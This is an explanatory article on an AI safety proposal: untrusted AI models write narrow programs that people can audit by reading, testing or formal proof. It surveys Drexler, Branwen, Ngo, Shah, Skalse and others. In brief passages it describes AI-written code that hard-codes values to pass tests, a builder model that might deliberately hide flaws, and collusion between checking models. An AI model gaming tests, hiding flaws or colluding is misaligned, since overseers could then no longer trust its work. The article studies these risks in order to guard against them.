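# Using AI labor to build auditable narrow software as a safety strategy

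## The proposal and the terms it needs

Using AI labor to build auditable narrow software is a proposed strategy for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An advanced AI would spend most of its effort writing specialized programs. People or simple checking tools would inspect the programs, which would then do work the AI might otherwise have done itself.

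An AI system could help fly a rocket to a space station in three ways. It could fly the rocket itself, reading the sensors and choosing each engine burn during the flight. It could advise a human flight controller, who would decide on each burn. Or it could write a guidance program in the months before launch. Engineers would examine that program, which would then fly the rocket with the AI switched off. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) uses the same example to argue that if a colleague worked out a new way of flying to the space station, nobody would put him on board to steer. They would ask him to write it as code, and then they would verify the code.

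If the AI flies the rocket, safety depends on how it behaves in untested circumstances. If it advises a human controller, safety depends on the controller telling good advice from bad within seconds, which becomes doubtful once the AI knows more about rockets than the controller does. If the AI instead writes a program to fly the rocket, the program is fixed, so engineers can examine it for as long as they like before anyone's life depends on it. The proposal is to use a written program wherever one can do the job, and to let the AI act or advise only where none can.

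The philosopher Luca Rivelli (2025), in *A Soft Landing into the Singularity*, calls a version of this "mediated control". A language model designs algorithms, people decide whether and how to apply them, and ordinary computers run them. Rivelli observes that hospitals and airlines already bind their staff to checklists because human judgment wavers under fatigue and stress. A language model picks its words by sampling from probabilities, so putting one in direct control would bring back the variability that the checklists were meant to remove. Randomness is probably the smaller problem, though. Engineers can turn the sampling off and get much the same answer to the same input every time, but the model will be no easier to inspect. Fixed rules help mainly because a check made today still holds tomorrow, and that requires rules that someone is able to check.

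### Builder, program and agent

The *builder model* is the advanced AI that writes the software. The *delivered program* is the finished software that does the task without the builder model. A *general agent* is a broadly capable AI system that does the task itself, deciding and acting at run time, while the work is under way. "Builder" and "agent" are roles, and the same model could fill either.

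*Narrow software* is a program that does one bounded kind of task and cannot act outside that task. Both its purpose and what it can access are limited. For example, a guidance program that receives sensor readings and controls engines, with no network connection, has few ways of doing anything else. Software is *auditable* if someone other than its maker can check it by reading, testing or proof. A neural network that only looks for tumors in scans is narrow, but it is not auditable in any strong sense because nobody can read it.

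Nobody can read a trained neural network because nobody wrote it line by line. Developers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, a roadmap from the AI company Conjecture, describes such systems as "grown" and ordinary software as "written". Today's general agents are built this way, so an outsider can test them but can hardly read them, let alone prove much about them.

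### Reading, testing and proof

A reviewer who reads source code can ask whether the program should do what it does, and may notice a danger that nobody had thought to rule out. But reviewers also miss flaws. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) recounts how Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of users. One programmer introduced that bug by mistake, whereas a builder model deliberately hiding a flaw would pick one that reviewers tend to miss. The volume of code is also a problem. The same essay mentions a 100,000-line compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 500 hours to read it.

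Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right ones. It takes little effort and finds many bugs, especially through fuzzing, where a tool runs the program on large numbers of random or malformed inputs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard objection that tests can typically show the presence of bugs but not their absence, and cites the explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket, which major testing efforts failed to prevent. Even a routine that takes only two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years.

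Testing has a further weakness when the programmer is an AI, because the AI can write code that passes the tests without working correctly in general. According to the essay, the AI-written compiler contains fixed values whose only purpose is to satisfy its test suite. Bursuc and colleagues hid their tests from the models they studied for this reason. Testing is also limited for general agents. An article in ACM Queue points out that developers' pre-release evaluations of AI systems can likewise reveal harmful behavior but cannot establish that there is none.

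*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program meets its *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do and must never do. The proof covers every permitted input, including those nobody tried, so it can catch faults that people reading or testing the code would miss. For example, encryption code may always give correct answers but take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an attacker who measures the time precisely can work out the key. A proof that the running time never depends on the key rules out this attack. The main weakness of formal verification is that somebody has to think to ask for such a proof.

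### What a specification has to contain

Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers into increasing order. The obvious specification is "the output is in order". A routine that throws the list away and returns an empty one meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. So does a routine that keeps the first number and drops the rest, an example from lecture notes at Northeastern University. The specification must also require the same items as in the input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) accordingly defines a correct sorting function *f* by a double condition:

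for every list *l*, *f*(*l*) is a permutation of *l*, and *f*(*l*) is sorted.

A permutation of a list contains the same items in any order. The permutation condition is not enough on its own either, because a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. The definition also has to count copies, as it does in *Week 9*, a course chapter on specifications. If it only required every number in one list to occur in the other, a routine could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still satisfy the condition.

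That chapter also contains a program, insertion sort, and a complete, page-long proof that it sorts correctly. The program returns an empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the number before the first item that is at least as large. The proof uses two facts about insertion, that a sorted list stays sorted and that the list gains only the inserted number and loses nothing. The program handles the empty list correctly. If it correctly sorts all lists of a certain length, these facts imply that it also correctly sorts all lists one item longer. It therefore works for lists of every length, which are infinitely many inputs.

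Even the double condition sets no limit on running time. A routine that tried every possible ordering until it found a sorted one would satisfy it, but would not finish a list of thirty items in the lifetime of the universe.

Weak specifications also occur in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand a random sample of programs that AI models had written and proved correct, five for each combination of language and problem source. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. Some of the weak specifications allowed trivial solutions, comparable to the empty list, even though the proofs were valid. The sample was small and the models date from 2025, but a model better at writing proofs would still have proved the wrong statement. One partial remedy, which *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends, is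 to write a slow program that is obviously right and prove that the fast one always gives the same answer.

### The proof checker and what lies beneath it

Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take great skill. A *proof checker* is a small trusted program that confirms that a proof is valid, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Tegmark says that 300 lines of Python are enough for one; the core of a checker in serious use is a few thousand lines. Either is short enough for people to examine completely. Proof checkers make possible what Bursuc and colleagues call *vericoding*, in which a person supplies a formal specification and an AI writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. If the AI makes a mistake or cheats in the proof, a sound checker rejects it.

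Proof checkers are programs, and they have bugs. Lean is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and much of the AI work on proofs uses it. According to the July release notes of Lean (2026), a malicious program could make that checker accept any theorem, including false ones. An independently written checker did not have this bug, which is a good reason to run more than one. But it had an unrelated bug, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both. The developers have fixed both bugs.

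A valid proof may also concern something slightly different from what the computer runs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text-handling function in Lean whose mathematical definition and compiled code gave different results. The firm used this mismatch to make Lean display a famously difficult theorem as proved in a few lines. The core checker was not at fault. The bogus proof relied on running compiled code, and anyone who accepts such a proof is also trusting the compiler.

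An experiment from April 2026 shows more clearly how much this matters for working software. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, along with a proof that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent then attacked the library with 105 million fuzzing runs. The runs exposed no memory errors in the verified code, but they found a crash in the part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the ordinary code on which every Lean program depends. Both faults were outside the verified code, in places an auditor could have listed in advance. The hardware is another such place. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, an essay on AI and formal methods, notes that leaking electric charge in a chip can defeat a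 program whose proof is flawless.

### Why labor matters

The idea of writing programs that people can read and prove correct is old, but for decades such programs lost ground to learned models. Building them by hand required specialists to write out the rules and knowledge. These specialists were scarce, and each new subject needed its own. Computing meanwhile kept getting cheaper, so it made sense to spend more on training and less on experts. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* reports that IBM's question-answering system Watson took a large team of experts four years, and guesses that one could now get similar performance by adapting an early language model in an afternoon. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* likewise attributes the limited use of formal verification to scarce expertise and the cost of writing proofs by hand. AI labor could end that shortage.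 *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a trial by the verification company Galois in which an AI coding agent completed many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to guide the overall proof. By September 2026, Trail of Bits could refer to a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Anthropic's model Claude, 13 million lines long. Cheap AI labor makes readable programs worth reconsidering, but for some tasks there may be no such program to find, however many hours go into the search.

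### Five questions for any case

Whether a delivered program is the better choice for a given task depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Can a program do the task? Often it can do most of it. The *fallback rate* is the share of tasks that the delivered program cannot handle and must pass to a person or a general agent. If it is 5% and the remainder goes to a general agent, then that agent is still running and still needs safeguards, and it probably receives the strangest cases.

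2. Can anyone check the program? That depends on how far reading, testing and proof will go, and on whether anyone can write the specification. Everybody agrees on what sorting is. In a voting system or a medical device the specification contains value judgments, and somebody has to have the authority to make them.

3. What does it cost? Most of the expense of a program comes early, in specifying, writing and checking it, with maintenance afterwards. A general agent costs something each time it does the task. AI systems now write code quickly and cheaply, which helps the program, but the number of repetitions matters a good deal.

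4. Who gains by choosing it? Public safety is a weak motive for a company that has to pay for the audit. There may be private advantages. In GitHub Next's *Agent Functions*, a software research group proposes that agents should write reusable, tested functions instead of working each task out afresh, and its reasons are those of ordinary good engineering.

5. What risk remains in the builder? Somebody still has to train the builder model and run it, with enough freedom to write and try out code. Engineers may have proved every line of the guidance program and still not know what else the builder did while it was writing it.

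## Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services and the pressure towards agents

Early writing about advanced AI often pictured one machine with its own goals, improving itself until nobody could stop it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought this picture merged developing a system with using it, which engineers usually keep separate. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts from how AI improves in practice. People choose a problem, design and train a system, test it and release it. AI systems can gradually take over each of these tasks. Progress could become extremely fast this way without any one system rewriting itself.

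Drexler calls the products *services*, which deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. His main example is translation, where a system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. A superb translator might need extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. Drexler argues that optimizing it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge at translating and leave no computation for anything else.

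One of the services is developing new services. Someone with a task that no existing service covers would order a new one, so the collection could in time do every task, even though no single service could. The name Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) refers to this coverage. In this scheme, a client who needs an agent, meaning a system that plans and acts, can have one built, but developers do not need such an agent to build systems. An AI industry could therefore be extremely good at making systems without containing any that pursue broad goals in the world.

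Separating development from use also has practical advantages. Development can use far more computation and information than a translator needs to run, and the translator does not have to include the tools used to build it. Developers can also test a stable product with a specific purpose at length before release.

The division of work between the builder model and the delivered program matches Drexler's, but he does not require the product to be auditable. Many of his services are neural networks, and he accepts that engineers may not understand how these work internally, provided they control what information each service receives and which other services it can communicate with. The risks he lists include that services could empower criminals and could help somebody build a dangerous agent.

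### Tool AI and distilled specialists

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier proposed a simpler idea called "Tool AI", first in a 2011 discussion and then at length in a 2012 essay. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre has since used the term for a wider class of controllable systems.) Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the core of the proposal. A tool and an agent both first calculate which action *A* would maximize some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. The tool then shows its user the calculation in a readable form, whereas the agent carries out *A*. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution, and he expected even very advanced AI to take the form of tools by default.

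The rocket guidance program described earlier is not a tool in this sense, because it performs each burn it calculates without anybody's approval.

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, came closer to the idea of a builder. He traces it to conversations around 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who was then chairing his doctoral committee. The report assumes a difficult situation. AI systems can already produce better AI systems, nobody understands their insides, commercial pressure ensures that people will use them, and there is no full solution to the safety problem. Drexler's suggestion is to give the improving AI a different target. Instead of a smarter system, developers ask for a smaller one that still passes a broad set of learning tests:

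Improve(base AI, object AI, metric(tasks, smaller)) → smaller AI

"MDL" stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly something can be described. Vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so a system compressed this way would lose it. The system could not work the words out again by reasoning, since nothing in logic favors an English dictionary over a Klingon one. Specific plans about the outside world also take up space and don't help with general learning, so they should disappear too. Developers would then teach each copy of the compressed learner one narrow subject, using material they had audited. They could remove its ability to learn afterwards, and link several such specialists together. In an engineering system, for example, one specialist would discuss the requirements with the user, another would turn them into a physical specification,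 and others would generate designs and test them in simulation.

People audit the teaching material here, not the finished specialist, which remains opaque. Another worry is that the AI doing the compressing might hide a plan inside something the tests require. Drexler answers that the process could rebuild the needed functions from scratch in compact form, and that developers could restart from a version saved before any trouble. Restarting is probably the more useful answer, though it depends on knowing when the trouble began. He also warns that specialists that are safe individually can form a risky system together, and that the reasoning used to design a circuit differs only by degree from the reasoning used to plan a strategy.

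### Why tools might become agents

Branwen thinks people will turn AI tools into agents. His argument begins with the time a person takes to approve an action. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process can save at most the time that part takes. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm only doubles the speed. As the algorithm gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay. If the algorithm takes a tenth of a second and the person takes ten seconds, removing the person makes the process about a hundred times as fast.

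The person may also contribute less to quality as the AI gets better. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the players, who were not necessarily grandmasters, picked among moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square, and people now mostly prepare openings. Somebody who only approves an AI's choices also loses the skill needed to judge them, so the approval becomes a formality.

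Customers also generally want a result rather than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than drive there. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to continue.

The other half of Branwen's argument, about intelligence, is that a system able to choose its own actions will learn better than one that takes whatever data it is given, even if the goal is only to answer questions. Suppose a material cracks at some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an experimenter wants to find it to within about a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range would take ten, since each test halves the range and 2^10 is 1,024. Branwen cites the general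 form of this result for a toy problem, where choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

He finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to compute before answering. During training, an algorithm can choose which examples to study next, or search for a better network design. A system can also act on its surroundings and learn from the results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict moves in records of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it encountered positions that were not in any human record.

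Branwen adds a proof that an agent need never be worse than a tool. An agent can do whatever the tool does by reporting without acting, and it can also act where that helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. If all this is right, anyone who insists on tools gives up both speed and intelligence, and will tend to lose to a competitor who uses agents.

### Which steps apply to a delivered program

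The argument about speed mostly fails against a delivered program, because people check its rule beforehand and don't have to approve each decision. The program then runs as fast as the hardware allows, which for many tasks is much faster than a large AI model could reason through each decision. It also gives the customer a result, so a program that drives the car would answer Branwen's complaint about directions as well as an agent would, if anybody could write it.

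But a person is still needed for the cases the program can't handle. Suppose a program handles 95% of cases in a tenth of a second and passes the rest to a clerk, who takes a minute over each. The average is then about 3.1 seconds a case, of which 3 seconds are the clerk's. By Amdahl's law, a faster program would barely reduce that average, and the temptation to replace the clerk with an agent is strong. The clerk is also in a worse position than the chess players, because he sees only odd cases and gets no practice on ordinary ones.

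Revision is slow for a similar reason. An agent can adjust at once when circumstances change, but a program needs a new version, which somebody has to audit. The delay hardly matters for a program that sorts numbers, but it could be decisive in a market where rivals change their behavior every day, and an owner might well be tempted to skip the audit.

An unattended program can also do harm quickly. Branwen cites Knight Capital, a firm that lost a fortune in 2012 through ordinary trading software, to show how hard it is for people outside the process to step in before losses mount. Removing the person is reasonable only if the software was checked well beforehand.

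The argument about learning applies chiefly to the builder. A builder model that can run experiments and choose its own data will probably write better programs, so developers have a strong reason to let it act. The product doesn't have to inherit this freedom. AlphaGo's self-play, for instance, was part of its training, and a program could likewise be the frozen result of a long exploration, though AlphaGo's own networks were not auditable. Some kinds of choice can even stay in the program, provided somebody can state the rule for choosing. The halving search for the cracking temperature chooses at every step which data to collect next, but it is a few lines of ordinary code, and one can prove that it stops after ten tests. Nobody has a rule as simple as that for a robot hand that has to learn to grip unfamiliar objects.

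Branwen's short proof still holds in this setting. A general agent could always run the program and do nothing else, so it can perform at least as well as the program, ignoring resource use. But to guarantee how the agent will behave, an auditor would have to show that it will never use any of its other abilities. This step is unnecessary for a program that lacks those abilities.

*Tools want to become agents* makes a separate argument, based on the planning task itself. If a tool is asked for the best plan to reach some goal with its owner's resources, those resources include the AI. It may be more effective than anything else the owner has, so the best plan could well be one in which the AI takes action. A route finder can't propose such a plan because it can only output routes, but a builder model with a broad assignment could. Asking the model to "write a program that does this" leaves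 much less room for such plans than asking it to "get this done".

### The exchange with Ngo and Shah

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepted much of Drexler's forecast. He thought it plausible that AI services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, and he thought a superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe. He objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

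Ngo supports the second half of this with the example of writing his own essay. As he wrote, he kept revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how to divide that work between an understanding service and a writing service. He accepts that an advanced AI might have parts, but doubts that people could specify or even understand them without being outcompeted by systems that learn their own internal divisions. This is a more serious objection to auditable programs than to Drexler's services, because an auditor needs parts that people can understand. The objection is strong for tasks that resemble writing an essay, but weak for compression or flight guidance, where engineers worked out a good way to divide the task long ago.

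Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the loop. A chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, has no further function. The separate services might then merge into one system with a goal like maximizing shareholder value. In his report, Drexler had already argued that speed matters in tactics, where he conceded that AI will often take control, but that quality matters more in strategy. He added that people can evaluate strategic advice and that senior decision makers will want to keep their authority. Ngo records that Drexler agreed such a merger would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threat models.

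In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah (2019) noted that in computer vision and language processing, single deep learning networks trained on the whole task had overtaken systems that people had divided into stages. Shah therefore expected structured collections of services to arrive first and integrated systems to replace them, task by task, as computing power, data and model size grew.

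Drexler answered by email, and Shah published parts of the reply. Drexler thought a unified agent only seems simpler or more efficient because its mechanism is hidden in an opaque box. He also thought that strongly optimizing a system for a bounded task constrains it, because this strips out whatever the task does not need. Shah agreed that the optimization in current machine learning is very task-focused, but kept his prediction that integrated systems would win. He was less sure that he and Drexler disagreed about whether such systems would pursue long-term goals.

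In the discussion under Shah's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked why getting an agent out of services would take a breakthrough, when someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and connect both to the internet. Shah suggested that Drexler would not call the result an AGI agent, since nobody had trained the whole system towards a single goal, and people could still inspect the plans. He granted that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough that everyone should accept them. A typical general agent today is built much as Dai described, with a language model that proposes a step, ordinary software that carries it out, and a loop that feeds back the result.

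### Open agency, and the forecast in 2026

Drexler's later work gives planning a larger role. In his 2023 essay *The Open Agency Model*, he models AI systems on an organization rather than a mind. Some systems propose plans, others criticize them, and people choose among the plans that remain. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps while others monitor the results. This arrangement can use very capable models, and it is meant to tolerate faults in some of them because others check their work. Writing a program fits easily into this structure, since the builder proposes the program, auditors criticize it, and the finished code carries out the plan.

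Such checks fail if the proposer and the critics collude. In his 2019 report, Drexler calls collusion fragile and easy to disrupt when the systems differ in what they know and do. It may be less fragile if a company uses copies of one model for every role, which is the cheapest setup. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler says that he assumes the importance of agent-focused concerns and does not dispute it.

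In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett identifies foundation models as the largest omission from Drexler's forecast. Developers train these large networks once on broad data and then adapt them to many uses, whereas Barnett had read Drexler's report as predicting that they would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post goes further, arguing that AI was already moving towards one huge system that acts as a unit, and that GPT-4 was more unified than Drexler's writing had suggested.

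General agents have become much more common since then. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that users want agents and that building them makes business sense. Later revenue figures support this. The spread of agents is evidence against Drexler's view that broad agents would offer no compelling value, and for Branwen's economic argument. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's narrower claim, which was about agents that rewrite themselves without limit. A coding agent that takes an assignment, finishes it and stops arguably meets his definition of a service. But Ngo complained in 2019 that "service" was a fuzzy notion, and if the word covers both a translator and a general agent, Drexler's forecast rules out very little.

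Drexler's separation of development from use has held up better than his prediction that there would be many specialized AI systems. The AI agents that wrote a compiler and a compression library were general systems, but the software they built was narrow. Foundation models have in effect supplied the service that develops new services, and what they build does not have to be general too.

The success of agents does not show that they would beat AI-written programs at bounded, repetitive work. Customers chose agents over human labor, AI that only gave advice, and software written by people. Cheap programs written by AI are a newer alternative, and for most tasks nobody has yet compared agents with them.

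## Having an untrusted model write a transparent program

Drexler separated building a system from using it, but he did not require that anyone be able to read the result. The AI researcher Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student at Oxford, made readability the main requirement in *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a short post from 2023. He starts by pointing out that someone who can follow a proof doesn't need to know whether the mathematician who wrote it was honest or competent. But someone judging a suggested chess move has to either trust the player who suggested it or be good at chess.

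Many computing problems are like proofs in this respect. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whoever supplied it. Much of what people want from advanced AI, however, is more like the chess move. Skalse mentions engineering, politics and economic activity, where people would struggle to verify a superhuman answer.

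People could try to verify each answer anyway, but constant checking defeats much of the purpose of automation. They could examine the network that produced the answer, or find grounds for trusting the training that produced the network, but nobody yet knows how to do either reliably for a large network. Skalse proposes adding a step. Instead of

training → neural network → output

there would be

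training → neural network → readable program → output

The network writes a program that chooses chess moves, and people study the program before it plays. They may still be unable to judge a particular move, but they know how the program chose it.

Skalse's main example is medical advice. Suppose developers want to be sure that no question can lead a language model to recommend homeopathy. They can train the model not to, and have people try to get it to do so anyway, but they can't try every question or interpret the model's weights. Alternatively, the model could write an expert system, a program that applies a large set of explicit if-then rules. If that program picks treatments from a fixed list that omits homeopathy, no question can make it recommend homeopathy, and developers can check this in a minute.

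The example is favorable because it concerns something the program must never do. To check that the program gives every patient the right treatment, an auditor would need a statement of what is right for each combination of symptoms, and nobody has one. The program also needs a way to take in the patient's account. A tick-box form would keep the whole system readable. A language model that filled in the form from a conversation would be more convenient, but if it misunderstood the patient, even correct rules could lead to the wrong treatment.

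The comparison with proofs is also inexact. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof by a fixed procedure, while someone who reads ten thousand medical rules can only form an opinion of them, whose reliability depends on the reader's skill and patience.

### The labor that expert systems needed

Skalse thinks expert systems declined mainly because they took so much labor to write, not necessarily because they performed badly. His evidence is Watson, the IBM system that beat the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Segerie and Gédéon, of the French AI safety center CeSIA, estimated in 2024 that Watson took about 100 person-years, rounding up from 15 people working for five years. Skalse imagines a fleet of AI programmers putting 1,000 years of work into such a problem over a weekend. That would take about 180,000 copies of a model working around the clock at human speed,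 or fewer if each copy worked faster.

Segerie and Gédéon go much further. They quote a forecast that the owner of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work. They estimate that Google's entire codebase took about 0.6 million years of work.

Watson is imperfect evidence, though. It used statistical learning to weigh the clues for and against each possible answer, so it was not a set of rules that someone could read from beginning to end. More labor would probably have produced a better Watson, but not necessarily a readable one.

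### If no readable program exists

Skalse doesn't know whether any readable program could do the job of a chief executive. He argues that if none could, interpretability would fail for that job too. Interpretability tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers, and in its strong form it would give a complete explanation that people could understand.

The argument is that if researchers completely explained a network that does a chief executive's job, a programmer could write that explanation as code, producing a readable program that does the same job. So if no such program is possible, neither is a complete explanation of the network.

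This argument holds for complete explanations, but much interpretability research aims for less. A method that only detected when a network was lying would be very useful, but nobody could turn it into a program that runs a company. The argument is also only about whether a readable program exists, not whether anyone can find it. A builder model might not find one in a thousand years of work, whereas researchers who study a trained network start with something that already does the task.

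A commenter on the post suggested a version in which the programmers also have the trained network. They could either explain that network or write any program that performs about as well and explain that instead. The second task is at most as hard as the first, because anyone who could explain the network could use the network itself as the program. It may well be easier, because the programmers can choose a structure that people will find clear.

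The commenter thought an explained program would be just as useful as an explained network. That is true if developers retire the network once the program is finished. But if they keep using it to write programs, they will have learned nothing about the network itself.

These arguments establish only that writing readable programs is no more hopeless than strong interpretability. Some skills may be too messy for either.

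### Edge cases, rules of thumb and mixed programs

One commenter, apparently the person another participant calls Beren, expected intelligence in general to be like this, because every known example, in brains or computers, is a large amount of optimized computation rather than an expert system. The commenter concluded that writing readable code for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of what people can, would be much harder than building AGI by ordinary training. Skalse agreed that it would probably be harder, but thought it unclear by how much. He added that he wanted a way to get trustworthy systems out of AGI and was not trying to avoid building it.

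Another commenter asked for an example of a task that would take a person more than a day to program, and on which an expert system would be stronger and more robust than a fairly small neural network trained on GPT-4's answers. The commenter suspected that no such task exists, because interesting tasks have too many edge cases, and mentioned judging the sentiment of a text. A program that counts positive and negative words will misjudge a film review that says "as thrilling as a bus timetable". A programmer can add rules for comparisons and irony, but the rules soon start to interfere with each other.

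Skalse had no example, but replied that some loss of performance is acceptable and that the program can take any form people can understand. The commenter had already granted that readable rules would help people understand a failure after it happened. In the film review example, then, a programmer could see exactly why the program failed and still be unable to make it fail less often.

Good judgment may also depend on rules that have no deeper reason behind them. A strong chess program may favor a random-looking feature of a position only because positions with that feature tend to win. Skalse didn't think this was a problem, provided people can understand the rule itself. People often give each other such advice, like solving a maze from the end, and if you keep asking "why?", eventually there is no answer. But the maze rule is easy to picture, whereas if a program combines ten thousand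 weighted features, no reader can tell whether a weight of 0.37 should have been 0.41. Someone replying in the thread suggested a lower standard for safety purposes, that people understand each rule well enough to tell that it does nothing harmful.

Skalse and this critic could agree on a mixed program, in which ordinary code handles most of the task and a learned part handles the rest. In the critic's example, AI labor would write a thousand short functions, each of which detects one feature of a chess position. A network would then evaluate the position from these features, and it could be smaller because it wouldn't have to detect them itself. Only an experiment can show how much smaller. Skalse agreed that readable programs will probably need a few opaque parts to compete, at least in some fields.

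How much an auditor can still establish depends on where the learned part is. Suppose a network in an insulin pump predicts the patient's blood sugar, and readable code calculates the dose and never exceeds a fixed maximum. The auditor can be sure the dose stays within the maximum without understanding the network. A bad prediction could still lead to a wrong dose within that limit, so the patient also needs the network to be accurate. If the network controlled the pump directly, the auditor could not be sure that the dose stays within the maximum.

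### Constructability

Segerie and Gédéon describe how a builder model might develop such a program, a method they call "constructability". Changes would be made through pull requests, which are proposed edits to shared code that others review before accepting. When the program fails at something, a language model would write an edit to fix it. Other models would review the edit and test the part it affects, and people could inspect it too. The project's history would show when each line was added and why, whereas in ordinary training nobody can say what a particular adjustment to the network's numbers was for.

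The builder has to be very capable, and deep learning is the only known way to make such a model, so nobody can guarantee that it is safe. It would stay in a laboratory under AI control, a set of precautions for getting useful work out of a model that may be hostile, and only audited code would leave. Segerie and Gédéon want a builder as good as a very good human programmer, though not the best, and would use it only to turn problem reports into edits.

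Segerie and Gédéon would also adopt the practices of careful software teams, such as extensive testing. SQLite, a widely used database program, has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. A program that controls a dishwashing robot would be tested in simulation before it controlled a real one, and it would not keep learning after release. Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft, writes new functions for itself as it plays. In their version, people would check all the functions beforehand and remove skills such as fighting humans.

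The plan requires an international agreement to keep powerful AI inside laboratories, because otherwise a company could just sell access to the builder. Segerie and Gédéon admit that such restraint looks unstable, though they think the world needs it with or without their plan. Companies have since sold increasingly capable coding agents.

A system called Eureka has been cited as evidence that AI can write down skills that seemed to require training. Some years earlier, researchers had spent two hours writing a formula that rewarded a simulated robot for doing a backflip, but the resulting flip was less elegant than the one they got by training on about 900 human judgments. In Eureka, a language model writes reward formulas like this, and they outperform the ones human experts write. These formulas make the goal of the training readable, but the robot's controller is still an opaque trained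 network.

Segerie and Gédéon also estimate how long a readable program might have to be. Someone who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At 10 lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, about as many as Apple's macOS. AI labor could plausibly write that much. But a person reading 200 lines an hour would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years, to read it all, so other AI models would have to do most of the audit. The program might be much shorter, since the chess engine Stockfish became far stronger over ten versions while staying at about 14,000 lines.

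They describe their proposal as armchair reasoning and consider their argument for its safety somewhat weaker than their argument for its feasibility. Their biggest uncertainty about feasibility is whether general, human-like performance requires densely connected networks, or whether separate parts that people can explain could match it.

### A flower recognizer made of parts

To test whether a skill can be divided up like this, Segerie and Gédéon built a program that recognizes flowers, mostly daisies, in photographs from the ImageNet collection. They divided a flower into a head, leaves and a stem, and the head into petals and a central disk. They used an existing tool to cut photographs into segments, sorted the segments by part, and trained a tiny network to recognize each part. Other tiny networks combined the results. Each network had fewer than 1,000 adjustable numbers, so people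 could hope to understand it, but they were still networks, not plain code. Segerie and Gédéon had planned for an AI model to sort the segments, but the models they tried were too unreliable, so they did it by hand.

The detector for flower heads was right 85% of the time, and the ones for leaves and stems about 90%. The complete recognizer reached 76% on a set of pictures in which half showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with about 1,000 adjustable numbers reached 92%, making a third as many errors. The recognizer made of parts did not lack capacity, since its leaf and stem detectors alone had 1,920 adjustable numbers between them. The result fits Shah's expectation that integrated systems would win.

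The division did have some of the expected benefits. On one picture, the researchers could see that the petal detector was working and the disk detector was not, so they knew what to repair. They also replaced the petal detector with one trained on slightly different data, and accuracy did not noticeably drop. People normally can't do this with an ordinary network because they don't know which of its numbers are used to recognize petals.

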